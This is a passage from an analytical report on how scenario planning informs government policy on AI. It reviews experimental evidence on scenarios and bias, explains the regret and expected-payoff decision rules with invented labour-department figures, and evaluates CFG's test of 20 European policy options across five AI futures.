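People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. "AI takes over payroll after a scandal about unpaid wages" can seem more likely than "AI takes over payroll", because the scandal gives a reason for the change. If scenarios make unusual futures seem more likely than they are, they might offset people's overconfidence in the future they already expect.

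The evidence for this is weak. Schoemaker had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, add that some of the questions, such as one about Olympic medals, had little to do with anything the students might manage. Their similar experiment didn't reproduce the results. Schoemaker objected that the 1993 experiments had never tested the conjunction explanation directly. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) accepted this in their reply to critics, which has the same main title. They regard their result as further evidence against the explanation but don't claim to have refuted it.

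Another experiment found the opposite effect. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students to forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those in a control group.

Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports an experiment in which 68 business students saw 20 weeks of past demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand and decided how many of each product to make. One group saw only the figures, and two groups also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product.

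The researchers had generated the figures at random around a fixed average of 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average, and those with scenarios missed it by 23 or 24. Forecasting software missed it by 11. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions and were just as overconfident as the others. They seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's demand and ignored the other.

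The stories in this experiment were designed to contain no useful information, and they were about next week, so the result is weak evidence about scenarios for 2030. But officials could make the same mistake. An official may find Take-Off convincing just after reading about an impressive new model, or prefer Slow Burn just after watching an AI ruin a spreadsheet.

### Do scenarios change what people choose?

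Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as a gain or a loss. For example, a minister might approve a plan that "keeps 600 of 1,000 clerks in work" but reject the same plan if it "eliminates 400 of 1,000 clerks' jobs". Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves and may have given higher marks to a more interesting exercise.

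Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts. A state transport department, a port and a federal transport agency in the US each invited planners, freight executives and other specialists to a one-day workshop on how to invest in transport infrastructure, such as highways and railway lines, over the next 30 years. Each expert gave an opinion on the investments beforehand, then joined a group that discussed them within a single scenario. In the afternoon, all the groups met, watched videos of every scenario and compared results.

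After working with one scenario, the experts tended to change their judgements to fit it. At the port, 71% of their judgements changed after the first session. When an investment looked useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, and when it looked wasteful, 69% became less favourable. A minister who reads only the most frightening AI scenario will probably be influenced similarly. This is a good reason for the groups in a stress test to compare their results before anyone makes a decision.

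Seeing all the scenarios had almost no effect on average confidence. At the port, the experts' average was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, although most individual judgements had changed. Experts who were certain at the start were much less likely to change their minds after seeing one scenario, partly because they couldn't become more certain.

The most encouraging result came from the federal agency. There, 27 experts each recommended an investment strategy for 13 types of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting aside money without choosing projects yet:

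| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Money for the type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The imaginary labour department would make this kind of change if it replaced its fixed ten-year software course with short courses it could rewrite. However, none of the workshops had a control group, so a day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts also learned from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible. The 351 answers came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than the statistical tests suggest. Nobody checked whether the experts still felt the same way a month later.

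Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which players had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch. But scenarios helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy. If governments behave the same way, scenarios will have the least effect on the policies that ministers consider most successful.

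### Asking for surprises

British scenario writers look for "plausible" extremes and use this word partly to free people from thinking about what is probable. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the word has this effect.

The researchers simulated one stage of a scenario exercise during the coronavirus pandemic. Some participants considered further waves of the virus in the UK, and others the UK housing market. They were asked for a high and a low outcome, which the researchers described as "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The first two words led to similar answers, while "surprising" led to more extreme ones.

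Participants worked alone, and a more extreme answer isn't necessarily a better one. Still, foresight teams could easily ask experts for surprising outcomes as well as plausible ones. In the British exercise, this might have produced a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts years before 2030, which the current set lacks.

Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues don't think anyone has yet run a scenario experiment with both a random sample and random assignment. They suggest repeating the same experiment in several real organisations. The Government Office for Science could run a small version. If 20 policy teams asked for help with scenarios, it could pick ten at random to go first, then have independent reviewers compare all 20 teams' plans without knowing which teams had used scenarios. Twenty teams are enough to detect only a large effect, but a smaller one wouldn't justify the time scenarios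 take.

### Why useful exercises get ignored

A scenario exercise may change officials' minds but not the policy. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares an exercise that succeeded with one that failed, and describes three ways organisations avoid change: defending a failing strategy, putting off the decision, or passing responsibility to someone else. Labour department officials might advertise the old software course more widely, commission another review, or ask the education ministry to decide. Interviews before an exercise can help show whether an organisation is ready to listen.

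Passing on responsibility is especially easy when the foresight unit is in charge of the scenarios and a policy team is in charge of the plan. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, argue that organisations need to link scenario planning to their other processes to get the full benefit. In government, the most powerful of these processes is usually the budget. A finance ministry could refuse to fund a ten-year programme until the department running it had shown how it would perform in several futures. Some departments would treat this as paperwork, but they would at least have to name someone responsible for the answers.

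Good work can also fail because of bad timing. *AI Preparedness*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives the example of a Dutch government advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI that never mentioned large language models. CFG says the council's report appeared three weeks before ChatGPT, but the Dutch original was published a year earlier, in November 2021. Even so, a team that takes several years to describe AI will probably finish with an outdated description.

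Ministers' short time in office is harder to fix. The labour department would pay for retraining in 2027, but most of the benefits would come in the 2030s, when someone else would probably be minister. A scenario set in 2040 makes delay even easier because nothing in it seems to require a decision this year. Foresight teams could reduce this problem by pairing each scenario with a current decision, such as whether to sign a ten-year contract for the software course.

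Past success also makes organisations reluctant to change. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues describe an experiment in which two randomly chosen groups did the same business task after a radical change in the market. One group saw figures showing that the company had done well, and the other saw poor figures. The group that saw good figures was slower to see that it needed a new strategy. A minister whose policy is already in trouble may therefore be more willing to listen to a foresight team.

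### Should AI scenarios come with probabilities?

GO-Science and the OECD decline to say how likely their AI scenarios are. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues provide the best argument for this. They think people can properly assign probabilities only when they can list every possible outcome, as with a roll of a die. Nobody can do this for AI and society in 2040. A team that divides 100% among five scenarios leaves nothing for a sixth that it hasn't thought of. It could add a category called "other", but this wouldn't help anyone decide what to prepare for.

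A low probability can also lead officials to dismiss a disaster that nobody knows much about. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues therefore want risk assessors to state the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, go further and propose a way to measure uncertainty in scenarios without using probabilities.

There is another problem with giving a probability to a whole scenario. The 2026 British scenarios combine six axes. If each scenario simply chose one half of each axis, and every half were equally likely and independent of the others, the chance of any particular combination would be:

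(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

The axes aren't really independent, but any detailed scenario will still be unlikely. A minister who saw "1.6%" next to Transformation Economy might ignore it, even if mass unemployment were quite likely in some other way. It makes more sense to estimate the chance of a capability trajectory, or of a single event such as a sharp fall in entry-level hiring.

However, withholding probabilities doesn't stop people from using them. A British minister, for example, called Take-Off "a pretty low-probability scenario". In the 2025 experiment, people also treated "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way, which weakens the case for talking only about plausibility. If officials are going to rely on rough odds anyway, they would do better to write them down where colleagues can challenge them.

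Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose a way to combine scenarios with probability forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Tetlock is known for running forecasting tournaments. A team first writes contrasting scenarios, then lists nearer-term events that would suggest which one the world is moving towards. Forecasters estimate the chances of those events, and the team scores their estimates against what happens.

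A common way to do this is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, it is:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance that payroll vacancies will fall by a fifth next year scores 0.09 if vacancies fall that much and 0.49 if they don't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. After a few dozen questions, the department would have a fair idea of whose forecasts to trust.

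A good record of forecasting next year's job vacancies doesn't prove that someone can predict the labour market of 2036, and the most important questions are often the hardest to score. But the two sides agree more than they seem to. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues accept that short-term forecasting is often possible because less can change in a short time. Forecasts of the next year or two could therefore help officials choose between scenarios, even though they wouldn't cover every possible future.

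### A choice between acting early and waiting

Suppose the labour department can either start retraining payroll clerks now or wait. It scores the benefits of each option, minus the costs, under three capability trajectories. The numbers are invented:

| Option | Slow progress | Continuing progress | Accelerating progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act early | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Wait | 7 | 5 | 0 |

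Waiting saves money and leaves clerks in jobs that still exist if AI progress is slow, but it does serious harm if progress accelerates, because colleges can't train teachers in time.

One way to choose without probabilities is to minimise the largest possible regret. The regret of an option is the difference between its score and the best score available in the same future:

| Option | Slow progress | Continuing progress | Accelerating progress | Largest regret |
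| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act early | 7 − 4 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 |

By this rule, the department should act early. The alternative is to choose the option with the higher expected payoff, which means multiplying each score by the probability of that future and adding the results. If s, c and a are the probabilities of slow, continuing and accelerating progress:

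Act early: 4s + 5c + 6a

Wait: 7s + 5c

Difference in favour of waiting: 3s − 6a

Waiting therefore has the higher expected payoff when slow progress is more than twice as likely as acceleration. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, waiting scores 5.0 and acting early scores 4.7. A modest change to 40%, 35% and 25% reverses the advice, with waiting scoring 4.55 and acting early 4.85.

Officials can make this decision without precise probabilities. They only have to judge whether slow progress is more than twice as likely as acceleration, since both options score the same if progress continues. But they have to commit to an answer, which a newspaper could quote if it turned out to be wrong. In the first example, they also have to accept a one-in-five chance of scoring zero. A minister could reasonably refuse that risk, because the country gets only one transition to advanced AI and so can't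 offset a bad result with better ones.

Officials can use the regret rule without estimating odds, but the result depends heavily on which futures they include. Suppose the department adds a complete stall in AI progress, in which acting early scores 1 and waiting scores 8. The largest regret from acting early is now 7, so officials following the rule would wait, even if a stall were almost impossible. A department that uses this rule should therefore remove scenarios that AI has already overtaken.

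Both rules also need believable scores, so someone has to decide how many wasted training places are as bad as one family losing its income. This is a political judgement, and ministers should make it rather than leave it to a foresight team.

### Early-warning indicators

As a third option between acting now and doing nothing, the department could design the courses and recruit a few teachers now, then expand the programme when an agreed warning sign appears. Suppose this scores 6 under slow progress, 5 under continuing progress and 4 under acceleration. Its largest regret would be 2, lower than for either of the other options. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, its expected payoff would be 5.3, the highest of the three.

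This works only if the warning comes in time. If the department misses half of all accelerations, and missing one is as bad as having waited, the average score under acceleration falls from 4 to 2. The largest regret is then 4, which is higher than for acting early. The department must catch at least three out of four accelerations to do as well as acting early under the regret rule. False alarms would also cost money, which these scores don't include.

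A long preparation time requires a surprisingly early warning. Suppose payroll jobs come under serious threat once AI can complete month-long tasks, which take a person about 167 hours. If task length doubles every 129 days and the department needs two years to prepare, AI's time horizon will grow about 50-fold in the meantime. The warning would have to come when the horizon reached:

167 ÷ 50 ≈ 3.3 hours

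AI had already passed that point on software tasks by February 2026, which shows why waiting until AI is close to the dangerous level could leave no time to respond. Payroll work is different from software, so the department isn't necessarily too late.

A fall in payroll vacancies would be more directly relevant than a software test, but it would also come later, and high interest rates could cause it too. The department should probably use both kinds of indicator. It could begin cheap preparations in response to a capability measure and wait for vacancies to fall before beginning expensive ones.

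Indicators are most useful if they would look different in different futures. Suppose slow progress is 2.5 times as likely as acceleration, so waiting has the higher expected payoff. Then something happens that is three times as likely under acceleration, such as an AI company handing most of its research to AI. The new ratio is:

2.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83

Slow progress is now slightly less likely than acceleration, and the department should act. A rise in the number of chatbot users would be much less informative, because it could happen in all three futures.

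Officials should also agree on the trigger and the response in advance. Otherwise, when the warning comes, they can argue that the figures are unreliable and ask for another six months of data. A written commitment also makes it harder for the most confident officials, whom scenarios are least likely to sway, to reinterpret bad news.

### Twenty policies in five futures

CFG's *AI Preparedness* is an unusually large public test of AI policies against scenarios. It uses five futures from CFG's *The future of AI*, which vary mainly in whether AI comes to automate its own research and whether one developer dominates:

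- **Plateau:** AI reaches technical limits, and many people use narrower systems.
- **Big AI:** A few companies control very capable AI.
- **Arms Race:** The US and China compete, and safety suffers.
- **Diplomacy:** An accident or strong evidence of danger leads countries to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI automates its own development and improves very quickly.

The team began with more than 40 policy options for Europe. Seven CFG staff members independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each future. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. CFG flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three staff members saw serious risks in particular futures. It kept the 20 options that performed well across the futures.

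The options that survived are still more useful in some futures than in others:

| Option | Most useful in | Less important in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create a single EU capital market | Big AI, Arms Race | Plateau |
| Hire more AI experts into government | Takeoff, Arms Race, Diplomacy | Plateau |
| Let firms sell AI across the EU under common rules | Plateau, Big AI | Arms Race |
| Protect tax revenue if AI replaces workers | Takeoff | Plateau |
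| Work with the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India | Arms Race, Big AI | Takeoff |

The advice to hire experts seems particularly sound, since a government needs people who understand AI however it develops. CFG wants them to have real authority as well as an advisory role, which would help with the problem of ownership. Special zones for data centres are more debatable, but CFG argues that they keep options open, because private companies decide whether to build and governments don't have to spend much in advance.

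CFG acknowledges that its scores depend on expert judgement and are only indicative. Its own staff did all the scoring, and many of the options came from earlier research that CFG helped write. Outside evaluators, including some who opposed the proposals, would have made the test more convincing. The Plateau scenario, in which AI progress has largely flattened by late 2026, has also become less plausible.

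An option that helps in every future can still be a poor use of money. In the labour department's example, acting early has a positive score in all three futures, but waiting may be the better choice. CFG considered how difficult each option would be to implement, but it didn't compare the options' benefits with what Europe could achieve by spending the same money elsewhere. Half of the 20 options aren't specific to AI, and many European leaders already wanted some of them, such as a single capital market. Those leaders can learn little from the test about how much more to spend on these plans because of AI.

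CFG also warns governments not to pick only the options they like, because the 20 policies depend on one another. A proposed "CERN for AI", for example, would need computing power from the new data-centre zones. Yet the staff scored the policies one at a time, and CFG concedes that its method doesn't capture these connections. CFG therefore hasn't tested the package it recommends. It could fix this by running two or three complete packages through the same futures, each with the same budget, including one without the most expensive projects.
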